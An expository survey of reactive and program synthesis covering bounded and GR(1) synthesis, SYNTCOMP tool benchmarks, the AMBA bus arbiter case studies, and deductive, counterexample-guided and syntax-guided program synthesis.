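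For the arbiter, the search begins with a limit of one state. A one-state machine can base its grants only on the current requests, so if both clients make requests at every step, it responds the same way every time and one of them never gets the bus. The solver therefore finds no one-state solution, but it finds a correct arbiter once the limit rises to two. Finkbeiner and Klein state that, in general, the propositional formula is satisfiable if and only if a machine within the limit satisfies the specification.

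The first machine the method finds has the fewest possible states, but it may not be what the designer wanted. The two-state arbiter, for example, still grants the bus to a client that never requested it. Finkbeiner and Klein also describe an extension that limits the number of cycles (paths that return to their starting state). They want machines that are simple in structure as well as small, and a machine with few states can have exponentially many cycles.

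If the specification is unrealizable, the search finds nothing however far the limit is raised, and it can stop only once the limit is doubly exponential. Some tools therefore run a second search in parallel, for a machine that plays the environment and defeats every system, and one of the two searches eventually succeeds.

Filiot and colleagues found that low limits on visits to bad states are usually enough, and later figures extend this finding to hundreds of specifications. Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues (2024), in *The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)*, cite these figures from the developers of Acacia bonsai, a newer tool that uses Filiot and colleagues' method. Of the 667 competition specifications that the tool solved, 546 needed a limit of 2, another 106 needed at most 5, and none needed more than 8. The developers stopped each run after about a minute, so specifications that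 need a high limit may be missing from the sample.

### Using synthesis to verify

For unrestricted specifications, no algorithm can make synthesis easier than verification, because anyone with a synthesis tool can use it as a model checker.

The trick is to write a finished machine as a specification. Take the two-state arbiter, and let x be an extra output signal that records its state, off while it serves client 1 and on while it serves client 2. With ↔ for "if and only if", the following formula describes the machine completely:

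¬x ∧ □(G1 ↔ ¬x) ∧ □(G2 ↔ x) ∧ □(¬x → (○x ↔ R2)) ∧ □(x → (○x ↔ ¬R1)).

For any sequence of requests, exactly one sequence of values for x, G1 and G2 satisfies the formula. A similar formula F can be written for every deterministic finite-state machine M. F fixes the initial state and gives the outputs and next state for each state and input. For a circuit, one clause for each gate and memory element is enough, so F is about as long as the circuit's description.

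To check whether M satisfies a property P, we can give the synthesis tool the specification F ∧ P, which is realizable exactly when M satisfies P. If M satisfies P, then M itself implements F ∧ P. Conversely, if some implementation satisfies F ∧ P, then F forces it to behave exactly like M on every input sequence. Its executions all satisfy P, so M's do too.

Suppose P is the requirement that client 1 gets a grant only at a step when it makes a request, □(G1 → R1). The arbiter violates P at the first step if no client makes a request. The synthesis tool finds F ∧ P unrealizable because the environment wins by sending no request at the start. A model checker's counterexample would be the same behaviour.

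Vardi describes a similar translation for Church's logic that encodes the circuit as a formula and reduces model checking to a satisfiability test. In the notation used here, M satisfies P exactly when F ∧ ¬P is unsatisfiable.

An algorithm that solved every synthesis problem quickly would therefore verify every finite-state machine about as quickly. Synthesis in general cannot be easier than verification, and the doubly exponential lower bound shows that it is strictly harder. But F is an unusual specification because it leaves the tool no choice. Synthesis can save effort only by using the choices that ordinary specifications leave open, or by restricting the problem.

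### Where a saving can come from

Suppose an engineer designs a bus arbiter with two 64-bit counters that record how many grants each client has had. When both clients want the bus, the client with the lower count gets it, and client 1 wins ties. This rule can lock client 2 out permanently, even though it looks fair. If both clients make requests at every step, the grants alternate until both counters reach their maximum, after about 2^65 steps. Client 1 then wins the tie, and its counter overflows to zero. It wins every contest until its counter reaches the maximum again, then wins that tie too and its counter overflows again, so client 2 never gets another grant.

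No test would run long enough to find this fault. A model checker has to handle 2^128 combinations of counter values because the engineer chose a design that has them. With two-bit counters, the same fault appears after six grants, so an engineer who thought to shrink the counters would find it at once. A synthesis tool given the same specification can return the two-state arbiter, whose correctness proof consists of a few pairs with the number 0.

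Engineers who know they will need a proof can also get this advantage by choosing a design that is easy to prove correct, and the complexity results don't prevent them from drawing a design with two states. A fair comparison is with a team that designs for verification from the start, and synthesis saves less by that comparison.

A synthesis algorithm can choose any implementation that satisfies the specification, but it won't necessarily choose a good one. *Lazy Synthesis*, by Finkbeiner and Jacobs, describes an earlier project in which Roderick Bloem and colleagues synthesised a controller for the Advanced Microcontroller Bus Architecture (AMBA), an industrial standard for communication between the parts of a chip. The result was about 100 times larger than the handwritten code. It also grew exponentially with the number of masters, the devices that can take control of the bus, while the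 handwritten code hardly grew.

Finkbeiner and Jacobs repeated the case with a smaller synthesis problem. A large part of the standard leaves the designer no choice, so they modelled that part by hand and synthesised only the policy for deciding which master goes next. Their algorithm repeatedly uses a solver to generate a machine within a limit on the number of states, checks the complete system for errors, and adds each error as a new constraint for the solver. If no machine meets the constraints, the algorithm raises the limit. The number of states in the resulting policies grew only linearly with the number of masters.

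The two results are not directly comparable, because the later project left less for the algorithm to do. Finkbeiner and Jacobs also manually added a signal that marks when a master has finished, so the policy could ignore almost everything else. The improvement came partly from a better algorithm and partly from people who understood the protocol well enough to remove most of it from the problem. The loop also contains a verification step, so synthesis and verification are less separate in practice than in the complexity table.

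### Tools and the synthesis competition

The reactive synthesis competition, SYNTCOMP, has compared tools on a shared library of specifications since 2014. The best LTL tool in 2017 used bounded synthesis. Strix, which translates the formula into a parity game, won the LTL tracks every year from 2018 until it stopped taking part in 2023. Jacobs and colleagues attribute its lead mainly to splitting and rewriting the formula and to solving the game while the automaton is still being built.

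Neither game-based nor bounded synthesis is better on every specification. On the 942 LTL specifications of 2021, the game-based tools together solved 842 and the bounded tools 761, but 27 specifications were solved only by bounded synthesis. The longest formula solved by a bounded tool had 74,236 characters, compared with 17,416 for the game-based tools. Jacobs and colleagues explain that complicated formulas slow down the game-based tools, while the bounded tools do worse when the necessary limit is high.

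The main current tools are ltlsynt and SemML. ltlsynt generally follows the textbook method of translating a formula into a parity game and solving the game to get a machine, with many refinements. *Dissecting ltlsynt* (Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues) describes these step by step. SemML adds machine learning to the same method. *SemML* (Kretinsky, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tool's first version ended Strix's long winning streak in the competition tracks that test only whether a specification is realizable.

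SemML relies on newer translations that produce a deterministic automaton without Safra's trees and label each state with the formulas that the rest of the execution has to satisfy. The tool can compute the next states from this label alone, so it can build the automaton piece by piece.

The tool needs only a small part of the automaton if the system has a strategy that keeps the game within that part. It therefore alternates between adding states and testing whether the part built so far determines who wins. If the system can win even when every unexplored position counts as a loss, it can win the full game, and the same holds for the environment. The machine-learning models use features of the labels to predict which moves are likely to win, and the tool explores those first. A bad prediction slows the search but cannot produce a wrong controller, because the game solver still has to prove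 that the system wins.

In *SemML 2.0*, Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026) tested the new version of their tool against the previous version, and against Strix and ltlsynt, on the 1,585 LTL specifications of SYNTCOMP 2025, allowing 30 minutes for each. They had trained their models on synthetic formulas, so the models had not seen the competition's specifications. All the tools solved 924 specifications in under 10 seconds and none solved 128, which leaves 533 that distinguish the tools.

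| Tool | Decided realizability | Produced a state machine | Produced a circuit | Typical circuit size, relative to the best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 | 1.5 times |
| SemML 1.0 | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 | 4.2 times |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 | 1.4 times |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 | 5.2 times |

The last column converts the competition's quality score, which drops by one point for each tenfold increase in size. It covers only the specifications that the tool solved.

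On the harder specifications, SemML 2.0 was on average 2.6 times as fast as Strix and 3.9 times as fast as ltlsynt. It decided realizability for 66 more specifications than Strix and built circuits for 45 more, which is substantial when the tools differ on only a few hundred. It still decided fewer than the 1,457 that at least one tool solved, so a designer could benefit from trying several tools. Constructing a compact circuit also takes considerable computation. ltlsynt decided 106 more specifications than it could turn into circuits within the time limit. SemML 2.0 has a faster mode that skips some minimisation, which solved 17 more specifications but produced noticeably larger circuits.

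These measurements come from the tool's own developers. *Natural Synthesis* reports that in the official 2025 competition, which allowed an hour for each specification, ltlsynt solved 1,297 and the older SemML 1,295. It also reports that language models paired with a model checker solved more than either. Křetínský and colleagues attribute SemML's defeat to an easily fixed crash on some new specifications. The organisers scheduled the 2026 competition results for 25 July, at the workshop SYNT 2026.

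The competition's organisers try to model-check every circuit, even though the tools are meant to produce circuits that are correct by construction, because a tool with a programming error can produce a wrong one. In a handful of cases between 2018 and 2021, a circuit was too large for the model checker, so the organisers could not confirm the guarantee separately and assumed the circuit was correct. These circuits might have been easier to check if the tools had made them smaller.

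### What the benchmarks represent

The results are good evidence that the doubly exponential bound poorly predicts how hard synthesis is for the specifications researchers write. Tools solved more than half of the 2025 library almost instantly, although some competition formulas run to hundreds of thousands of characters. The library is also useful for measuring how a tool's performance changes as a specification grows, for example from an arbiter with two clients to one with twenty.

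The overall percentages are less informative. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the specifications come from participants' own research, from the literature and from automatic generation. When more than one tool can easily solve every existing version of a specification, the organisers generate larger ones. The winner solved 98 percent of the library in 2020 but 90 percent in 2021, because the organisers had more than doubled its size in between, largely with harder versions of old problems. The share that no tool can solve therefore depends heavily on how far the organisers scale up each specification.

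Many entries are also near-copies of one another. *Natural Synthesis* describes a detector that signals when all its clients have finished. The 2025 library contains ten versions of it, one for 27 clients and the others for fewer. A trick that works for this detector can add ten solved specifications to a tool's total, though an engineer would count them as one design.

An industrial project would differ in ways that the library cannot measure. Half of the specifications in 2021 had at most four input signals and three outputs, and the largest had 70 inputs. Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that industry has not adopted synthesis, so few of the specifications can have come from companies using it in production. Every entry is also a requirement that somebody had already managed to write in temporal logic, so the results don't include the time this took, the errors made along the way or the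 requirements that nobody could formalise.

The competition also compares synthesis tools with each other, not with engineers who design a circuit and then model-check it. Comparing the two approaches would require giving the same informal requirements to two teams, one using each approach, and recording all their work, including the specification, design, computing time and repairs. The number of formulas solved measures only the computing part of synthesis.

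## Specifications restricted so that synthesis is fast: GR(1) and other fragments

Synthesis from linear temporal logic (LTL) can take doubly exponential time because it requires turning an arbitrary formula into a deterministic automaton. A designer can avoid this step by writing the specification in a fixed form whose parts are already deterministic. The best-known such form is generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1). In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (2011), Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues describe the GR(1) synthesis algorithm in full and try it on a real bus protocol.

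### The form of a GR(1) specification

A GR(1) specification has three layers, and each layer has a part for the environment and a part for the system. Initial conditions restrict the first step. Rules restrict how one step may follow another, so they have the form □φ, where φ mentions only current signals and their values at the next step. Recurring conditions have the form □◇p, which means that p holds infinitely often. The recurring conditions combine into one implication:

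(□◇p1 ∧ … ∧ □◇pm) → (□◇q1 ∧ … ∧ □◇qn).

If each of p1 to pm holds infinitely often, then each of q1 to qn must too. The p's and q's are Boolean combinations of signals, without temporal operators. The "1" in GR(1) refers to the single implication, and "generalized" means that each side may list several conditions.

Suppose a robot has to keep visiting both halves of a building. The left half is a single room. The right half has a room and a pit, which the robot can enter from that room but cannot leave. People open and shut the door between the two rooms as they like. The environment controls the signal "open". The system controls L, R and P (left room, right room and pit), exactly one of which is on at each step.

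| | Environment | System |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition | ¬open | L |
| Rules | none | □(L → ○(L ∨ (R ∧ open))) |
| | | □(R → ○(R ∨ P ∨ (L ∧ open))) |
| | | □(P → ○P) |
| Recurring conditions | □◇open | □◇L and □◇(R ∨ P) |

In this kind of game, the environment moves first at each step, so the robot knows whether the door is open before it moves. Without the assumption □◇open, the specification would be unrealizable, because people could keep the door shut forever. The system must also obey its own rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its rules, so it cannot break a rule of its own early to prevent the environment from satisfying a recurring assumption.

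*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) presents a program that infers specifications from recorded executions. Earlier programs of this kind did not separate assumptions about the environment from guarantees about the system, so synthesis had to allow for every possible input, and the inferred specifications were often unrealizable.

### Three nested loops

The robot's game has six states, since the robot can be in three places and the door can be open or shut. The algorithm uses the same backward step as for parity games, which computes force(S), the set of states from which the system can force the next state into S. From "left, open", for instance, people may shut the door, which leads to "left, shut", or leave it open, which lets the robot choose between "left, open" and "right, open". So "left, open" belongs to force(S) if S contains "left, shut" and at least one of the other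 two.

The algorithm computes three fixed points, one inside another. A fixed point is a set that stays the same when the computation is applied to it again, and the algorithm finds each one by repeating a step until nothing changes. For a goal q and an assumption p, the innermost step replaces the set X by

(q ∧ force(Z)) ∨ force(Y) ∨ (¬p ∧ force(X)).

- The innermost loop starts with a large set X and shrinks it. It keeps the states from which the system can either remain forever where p is false or reach a state that one of the first two terms covers.
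- The middle loop starts with an empty set Y and enlarges it, combining the results for all the assumptions. It collects the states from which the system can reach the goal in finitely many steps, unless some assumption fails forever.
- The outer loop starts with every state in Z and shrinks it. It removes states from which the system cannot reach the current goal, or can reach it only by giving up a later one.

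The algorithm handles the goal L first, with Z containing all six states and Y empty. The innermost loop begins with all six states and immediately removes "right, open" and "pit, open", where the door is open but the robot is not in the left room. It then removes "pit, shut", because people may open the door and the robot would still be in the pit. It keeps "right, shut", because either the door never opens and the assumption fails, or it opens and the robot crosses to the left room. This leaves "left, shut", "left, open" and "right, shut".

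The middle loop then adds "right, open". From there the robot can reach "right, shut" if people shut the door and "left, open" if they don't, and both states are already in the set. Further rounds never add the pit, so Z shrinks to the four states where the robot is in a room.

The other goal is R ∨ P, which the pit satisfies. But the algorithm counts a state as reaching the goal only if the system can continue from it into Z, and the pit is no longer in Z. The innermost loop finds "right, shut", "right, open" and "left, shut", and the middle loop adds "left, open". Another pass through both goals removes nothing, so these four states are the winning region. The robot starts at "left, shut", so the specification is realizable.

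The sets computed along the way also provide the controller. The controller stores its current goal and switches to the next one when it reaches it. Otherwise, it moves to a state that the middle loop found earlier. If it cannot do that, it stays in the innermost set, where some assumption is failing. The robot therefore crosses whenever the door opens, and waits otherwise. If the door never opens, waiting forever satisfies the specification because the assumption has failed.

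### What the cost bound measures

With m assumptions, n guarantees and N states, the algorithm needs O(mnN²) symbolic steps, each of which applies the force operation to a whole set. Starting each inner computation from an earlier result instead of from scratch reduces the factor for the three nested loops from N³ to N².

GR(1) synthesis is often called polynomial because its running time is polynomial in N, the number of states. Each combination of signal values is a separate state, so k Boolean variables give N = 2^k. With 20 variables, N is about a million and N² about a trillion, and each further variable quadruples the N² bound. The time is exponential in the length of the specification, as Bloem and colleagues acknowledge, whereas synthesis for general LTL takes doubly exponential time.

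The bound also counts every symbolic step as one unit, though some take much longer than others. Tools store a set of states as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a graph of yes-or-no questions about the variables, with identical parts stored only once. A small diagram can represent a very large set, but its size depends heavily on the order of the questions. A tool may therefore need only a few steps but still spend hours looking for an order that keeps the diagrams small.

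### An arbiter for an industrial bus

The AMBA controller that Finkbeiner and Jacobs later revisited comes from a case study by Bloem and colleagues. It arbitrates access to the standard's Advanced High-performance Bus, which up to 16 masters can request. A master can request a locked transfer, which nothing may interrupt, and can send data in bursts of one transfer, four transfers or an unspecified number.

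The specification has four assumptions and eleven guarantees. One guarantee is that a new access starts only when the receiving device is ready. Another is □◇(¬request ∨ owner) for each master, so a master that keeps requesting the bus eventually owns it. The AMBA standard does not require this fairness, but without it an arbiter would not have to serve any master. The specification omits longer bursts and the optional ability to split a burst.

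All but three of the formulas fitted the GR(1) form directly. One exception was the assumption that a master holding the bus for a locked burst of unspecified length eventually withdraws its request. The team replaced it with a three-state automaton, a new variable to record the automaton's state, and a recurring condition on that variable.

Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The tool spent only a small part of this time deciding whether the specification was realizable. It spent most of the time constructing the strategy, mainly reordering BDDs. With one master, the circuit was about as large as a handwritten one, and the hundredfold gap described earlier is for ten masters. The synthesized arbiter served the masters in turn and worked without problems alongside handwritten masters and clients.

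Bloem and colleagues found the specification hard to write because the standard is ambiguous in places and they needed extra signals to express what it requires. They point out that a hardware engineer has to resolve the same ambiguities, and that the same signals would help in verifying a handwritten arbiter. Much of the specification work would therefore be necessary for post hoc verification too.

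Bloem and colleagues also found that the specification was short enough for outsiders to read. The help desk at ARM, the company behind the standard, quickly found errors in an early version. Synthesis exposed mistakes too, because a wrong specification either was unrealizable or produced an arbiter that behaved nonsensically, but finding the cause was much harder. They conclude that synthesis removes the need to verify the circuit, but that somebody still has to validate the specification. The generated circuit was also too complicated to modify by hand.

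Later teams showed that much of the synthesis time depended on how the specification was written. In *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010) ran the same tool on an earlier version of the specification and on their rewritten one.

| Masters | Time, earlier version | Time, rewritten | Gates, earlier version | Gates, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
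| 2 | 2 s | 1 s | 982 | 182 |
| 6 | 677 s | 86 s | 12,448 | 1,443 |
| 10 | 18,789 s | 630 s | 45,912 | 2,825 |
| 16 | no result | 3,630 s | no result | 6,056 |

The rewritten specification is longer, with nine assumptions and twelve guarantees. Godhal and colleagues added a signal for the type of transfer, which made two auxiliary variables unnecessary, and described the masters' allowed behaviour in more detail. Extra assumptions can make synthesis easier because the arbiter has to handle fewer behaviours, but each assumption must also hold for the real masters. The improvement is large, but it came from experts who knew both the protocol and the synthesis tool. An engineer who writes a correct specification in a form that the tool handles poorly may get a circuit 16 times larger, or no circuit at all.

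Filippidis, Murray and Holzmann (2016), in *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis*, went further, synthesising an arbiter for 16 masters in about five minutes and reaching 33 masters. They stored the number of the current master as an integer and replaced an array of lock requests with two bits. These changes made synthesis about a hundred times faster, but the strategies still grew exponentially because the tool stopped reordering BDDs in the final phase of construction. Either keeping the reordering on or merging all the fairness guarantees into a single automaton solved the problem. The lack of reordering may not explain the growth in the original study, where reordering took most of the time.

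An arbiter for eleven masters is very similar to one for ten, so solving each case from the beginning seems wasteful. Bloem, Jacobs and Khalimov (2014), in *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study*, instead synthesised a component that serves one master and can be copied into a ring of any size. They first had to rewrite the specification so that each component could work from local information. They then used a form of bounded synthesis, rather than the three nested loops, to produce a 14-state component in about an hour.

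### Requirements that do not fit

GR(1) cannot express strong fairness, also called a Streett condition, which requires for each of several pairs that if p holds infinitely often, then q does too. Suppose clients may withdraw their requests and the arbiter may grant the bus only to a client that is currently asking. If both clients ask once, at the same step, and never again, one of them goes unserved. No arbiter can therefore guarantee a grant for every request. But an arbiter that favours whichever client it served less recently can guarantee

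(□◇R1 → □◇G1) ∧ (□◇R2 → □◇G2),

so a client that keeps coming back gets the bus infinitely often. GR(1) allows only one implication, and the closest attempt is (□◇R1 ∧ □◇R2) → (□◇G1 ∧ □◇G2). This would let the arbiter ignore client 1 forever if client 2 ever stopped asking.

Requirements of the form ◇□p, such as "the robot eventually stays in the left room for good", are also excluded as guarantees, because no deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise them. Filippidis and colleagues note that a single Streett or parity-style condition of low rank can still be handled in time polynomial in the number of states, but nobody expects this for higher ranks unless P = NP.

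Some requirements fit GR(1) only after translation. For example, □(R1 → ◇G1) is not a recurring condition, but the designer can add a variable w1 that is true while client 1 has an unanswered request. The rule □(○w1 ↔ (○¬G1 ∧ (w1 ∨ ○R1))) updates w1, an initial condition sets its first value, and the goal becomes □◇¬w1. In effect, the designer supplies a small deterministic automaton. Tools can construct one automatically for any formula that refers only to the past. For other formulas, the designer may have to build it by hand. Every automaton adds variables, which multiplies N.

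Bloem and colleagues argue that this does not burden the user too much, because engineers naturally divide requirements into assumptions and guarantees, most of these are simple, and specifications with no deterministic translation are uncommon. Their evidence is the AMBA arbiter, a buffer from an IBM tutorial, and other hardware designs from the same research project. These examples support the claim for control circuits of modest size. They are weaker evidence of convenience, since Filippidis and colleagues found the translated AMBA formulas much less readable and hard to modify.

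Bloem and colleagues report that Hadas Kress-Gazit, David Conner and others also used the algorithm in robotics, to produce controllers for cars that search for a parking space on their own. The synthesised controller makes the discrete decisions, such as where to drive next, and a separate continuous controller moves the car. Tasks like this suit GR(1) because a map translates directly into rules about which places are adjacent, and visiting places repeatedly is a recurring condition.

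A robot's user need not write all of this by hand. *INPROVF* (2025), which uses language models to repair robot controllers, explains that software can generate much of the specification from the map and the robot's skills, including obvious facts such as that one object cannot be in two places. The user then describes the task. If the real environment violates the assumptions while the robot is running, the guarantee no longer applies. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) identifies the accuracy of the model as one of the main difficulties in deploying synthesis on real robots, along with computing time and the kind of guarantee obtained.

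### Other restrictions

LTL on finite traces, or LTLf, has the same operators as LTL but describes executions that end, so it suits a delivery or assembly task better than a bus arbiter. Synthesis from LTLf does not need Safra's trees, and the system wins the resulting game by reaching an accepting state. The worst case is still doubly exponential, but the algorithms are much simpler. In *Synthesis United*, Vardi (2022) argues that these advantages make up for the lost expressiveness, and that finite-horizon reasoning helps even in applications that run forever.

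Deadlines are another way to simplify the problem. Requiring a grant within ten steps, rather than eventually, turns the arbiter's response property into a safety property, and is often closer to what an engineer wants. Extended bounded response LTL has operators for such deadlines and can express exactly the safety properties that LTL can. Its formulas translate into symbolic deterministic automata, which avoids listing states one by one, but it cannot express liveness properties. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues restore some liveness in *Fairness, Assumptions, and Guarantees for Extended Bounded Response LTL+P synthesis* by adding recurring conditions and a division into assumptions and guarantees. They solve the extended problem as a series of safety problems. Their logic permits more complex safety rules than GR(1), so a designer can write a deadline directly instead of adding variables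 to count steps.

The logics GXW and GXU consist of rules similar to those in industrial requirements documents, such as "when T, the system shall A until R". For an automatic door, a rule might state that when someone enters the detection field, the motor runs until the door is fully open. These logics exclude nested "until" operators and limit what a rule may require. These restrictions allow an algorithm to build a small machine for each rule and then check whether the rules conflict. Engineers have used GXW to generate programs for industrial controllers, though its original synthesis method was incomplete when rules depended on one another.

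Ye and Ruess (2024), in *Efficient Reactive Synthesis*, extend GXW to GXU and claim that synthesis takes time polynomial in the length of the specification, which would be far better than GR(1). The claim is too strong, because GXU allows the rule □φ for any propositional formula φ. If φ contains only outputs, the rule is realizable exactly when φ is satisfiable, so a polynomial algorithm for all of GXU would prove that P = NP. The method may still be fast on the simple rules that engineers write.

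None of these restrictions helps much with data. A single 32-bit input has over four billion possible values. In *Temporal Stream Logic*, Finkbeiner, Klein and colleagues wanted to synthesise a controller for a simulated racing car. The controller needed only about as many control states as the AMBA arbiter, but it had to process data from more than 20 sensors, and existing tools failed to synthesise it.

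Temporal Stream Logic separates control from data. A specification can refer to tests such as "music is playing" and operations such as "play this track from this position" without defining how they work, so the synthesised controller must be correct whatever they compute. The tool first treats the result of each test as an arbitrary input from the environment. If the environment can win only by giving different results for the same test on the same data, the tool forbids that inconsistency and tries again.

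This produced a working controller for the car, as well as a music player for Android phones. The player pauses when the user leaves the app and resumes at the same place when the user returns. If the designer later decides that it should resume only if music was playing before the user left, handwritten code needs a new variable and changes in several places, while the specification needs a change to one formula.

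The logic is undecidable, so the tool may run forever without an answer. The guarantee also covers only the control. For the car, it covers when to steer or change gear, but not whether the steering function calculates the right angle. Somebody still has to write that function and verify it by other means.

Another approach keeps the arithmetic in the specification. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (Maderbacher and Bloem, 2025) extends GR(1) to integers and real numbers. In its example, a robot travels between the two ends of a track while wind pushes it up to one step either way, and a single controller has to work for every track length. The tool synthesises controllers for a few specific lengths, generalises them into one program, and tries to prove that program correct for all lengths. If the proof fails for some length, the tool adds that length to its examples and repeats.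 This problem is undecidable too, so the loop may never finish. When it does, the size of the controller does not depend on the length of the track.

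## Synthesising programs: deduction, counterexamples and restricted grammars

A controller with finitely many states gives a model checker finitely many cases to examine. Ordinary programs work on lists of any length and integers of any size, and for them both verification and synthesis are undecidable in general. One specification shows both limits. For a fixed Turing machine M, it requires a program to return, for every number n, an output z such that M has not halted after n steps. If M never halts, the program that always returns 0 satisfies this requirement. If M does halt, no program satisfies it. A verifier that could always determine whether "return 0" is correct would therefore solve the halting problem, and so would a synthesis algorithm that could always determine whether a correct program exists.

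This rules out a method that works for every program, but not methods that often work. Some search for a proof and may not find one. Others restrict the programs they consider until a search becomes practical.

### Extracting a program from a proof

Deductive synthesis treats programming as theorem proving. In *On Program Synthesis and Program Verification* (1970), Manna and Waldinger observed that synthesis and verification need closely related kinds of automated deduction. They later presented a system of rules for synthesis in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis* (1978). A specification in this system relates an output z to the input. For the integer square root of n, it is z² ≤ n < (z + 1)², which defines the answer without suggesting how to compute it. The theorem states that such a z exists for every legal input. Its proof must be constructive, meaning that it shows how to find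 z, so that an algorithm can extract a program from it.

Manna and Waldinger keep the proof in a table with an extra column for the output. The column has no effect on the proof and only records the piece of program built so far. Their rules can derive the maximum of two numbers a and b in five rows:

| Row | Goal still to prove | Output | Where the row comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z ≥ a ∧ z ≥ b ∧ (z = a ∨ z = b) | z | the specification |
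| 2 | a ≥ b | a | row 1 with z = a, simplified |
| 3 | b ≥ a | b | row 1 with z = b, simplified |
| 4 | ¬(a ≥ b) | b | row 3, because ¬(a ≥ b) implies b ≥ a |
| 5 | true | if a ≥ b then a else b | rows 2 and 4 combined |

In each row, the output satisfies the specification if the goal holds. If a ≥ b, then a is a correct output (row 2); otherwise, b is (row 4). The last row therefore combines the two outputs into a conditional. Nothing remains to be proved, so this conditional is the finished program.

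Case analysis in the proof becomes a conditional in the program, and induction becomes recursion. As Waldinger (2022) explains in *Deductive Synthesis of the Unification Algorithm*, the prover may assume that the program under construction already works on all smaller inputs. To find the largest element of a list l, for example, it can assume that max(tail(l)) is the largest of the elements after the first. Using this assumption puts a recursive call into the program, as in one of Manna and Waldinger's examples: "if max(tail(l)) ≥ head(l) then max(tail(l)) else head(l)". The recursion terminates because a list cannot keep getting shorter forever.

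A correct proof can still yield a useless program. Suppose the task is to find the inverse of x⁻¹·y⁻¹ in a group, a structure with multiplication and inverses. The answer (x⁻¹·y⁻¹)⁻¹ is correct but only restates the question. In *Program Synthesis in Saturation*, Hozzová, Kovács and colleagues (2024) let the user mark a symbol as uncomputable, which bans it from the program but not from the proof. With the inverse marked this way, their theorem prover, Vampire, returns y·x. This works only if the user anticipates the trivial answer.

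Manna and Waldinger had no implementation in 1978. Vampire now has a synthesis mode, described in *The Vampire Diary* (2025), that constructs the program while it proves the theorem. Hozzová and colleagues compared it with cvc5, a solver that can also synthesise programs, on the task of synthesising a program that finds the maximum of n integers. Vampire took 0.03 seconds for five integers, 1 second for 15 and 215 seconds for 23. cvc5 took 257 seconds for 23, and neither finished within five minutes for more than 23. A programmer would write a loop that works for any number of integers, but this version of Vampire's method produces only programs without recursion, so every extra input makes the program longer.

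Recursive programs are harder to synthesise. The standard test case is unification, which makes two expressions identical by substituting for their variables. For example, replacing X with b and Y with a unifies the pairs (X, a) and (b, Y). Incorrect versions of the algorithm have appeared in widely used textbooks. Manna and Waldinger derived a unification algorithm by hand in 1981, and in 1985 Lawrence Paulson verified it after the fact with an interactive proof checker. A complete automatic derivation came only in 2025, in Waldinger's *Automating the Derivation of Unification Algorithms*. The theorem prover Snark found the proof, and it produced dozens of different unification algorithms from the same specification.

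The search for the proof was automatic, but it required a good deal of human work beforehand. Waldinger had to write a theory of expressions and substitutions for the prover to use. He gave the program a third argument, which records the substitutions found so far, because he suspected this would make it easier to synthesise. He also had to add a condition to the specification on which variables the answer may contain, because otherwise the prover could not show that the recursion terminates. A user of unification would have no reason to ask for that condition, so some of the thought that would have gone into the program went into the specification instead.

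Waldinger acknowledges that deductive synthesis has had little effect on software engineering, although NASA used Amphion, a deductive synthesis system, to construct software for the Cassini mission to Saturn. *Synthesis Benchmarks for Automated Reasoning* (Hajdu, Hozzová and colleagues, 2025) gave the field its first standard set of test problems in its usual format. Language-model agents, such as those in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026), have revived the idea of developing code and proof together.

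### Learning from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis separates finding a program from proving it correct. A synthesiser looks for a program that is correct on a short list of example inputs, and a verifier then checks that program on all inputs. If the verifier finds an input where the program fails, that input is added to the list and the synthesiser searches again.

For the maximum of a and b, suppose the synthesiser may use a, b and conditionals that compare them, and tries shorter expressions first.

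| Round | Examples so far | Candidate | Verifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | a | fails on (0,1), where it returns 0 |
| 2 | (0,1) | b | fails on (1,0), where it returns 0 |
| 3 | (0,1), (1,0) | if a ≥ b then a else b | correct for all integers |

The examples let the synthesiser discard some wrong programs without calling the verifier. Between rounds 2 and 3, for instance, it may come across "if b ≥ a then a else b", which computes the minimum and so returns 0 on (0,1) instead of 1. Two examples do not always rule out every wrong program. If the synthesiser may also use addition and the constants 0 and 1, then both "1" and "a + b" are correct on (0,1) and (1,0). The verifier would refute the first with (0,0) and the second with (1,1).

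Every round contains a complete verification problem. The verifier is usually an SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas about integers and other data can be true. In round 1 it looks for integers a and b for which the output a violates the specification. In round 3 it does the same for the conditional and establishes that there are none. Verifying a handwritten maximum function after the fact would involve the same check. The synthesis loop checks programs while constructing them and may need many checks where a good programmer would need one, but nobody has to read the counterexamples and repair the program.

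The guarantee depends on the verifier covering all inputs, because people can misjudge even tiny specifications. *What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a function f on pairs of integers that must satisfy f(x,y) = f(y,x) and f(x,y) ≥ x. It lists x + y as one solution, but x + y fails for x = 0 and y = −1, a counterexample that an SMT solver would find at once.

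### Programs with holes and grammars

The search for the maximum was short because the synthesiser had few expressions to try. In sketching, the user narrows the search by writing most of the program and leaving holes for the synthesiser to fill. The sketch "if ?? ≥ ?? then ?? else ??" has 16 completions when each hole may contain a or b, and two of them compute the maximum. Allowing 0 and 1 as well gives 256 completions, and allowing arbitrary expressions gives infinitely many.

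Syntax-guided synthesis (SyGuS) generalises this. The user supplies a specification and a grammar, and the tool must find an expression in the grammar that satisfies the specification. One grammar for the maximum of a and b allows a, b, 0, 1, sums and conditionals. Caulfield and colleagues write that deductive synthesis traditionally assumed nothing about the program's form, while later methods restricted it to speed up the search. SyGuS gave these methods a common input format and an annual competition, last held in 2019.

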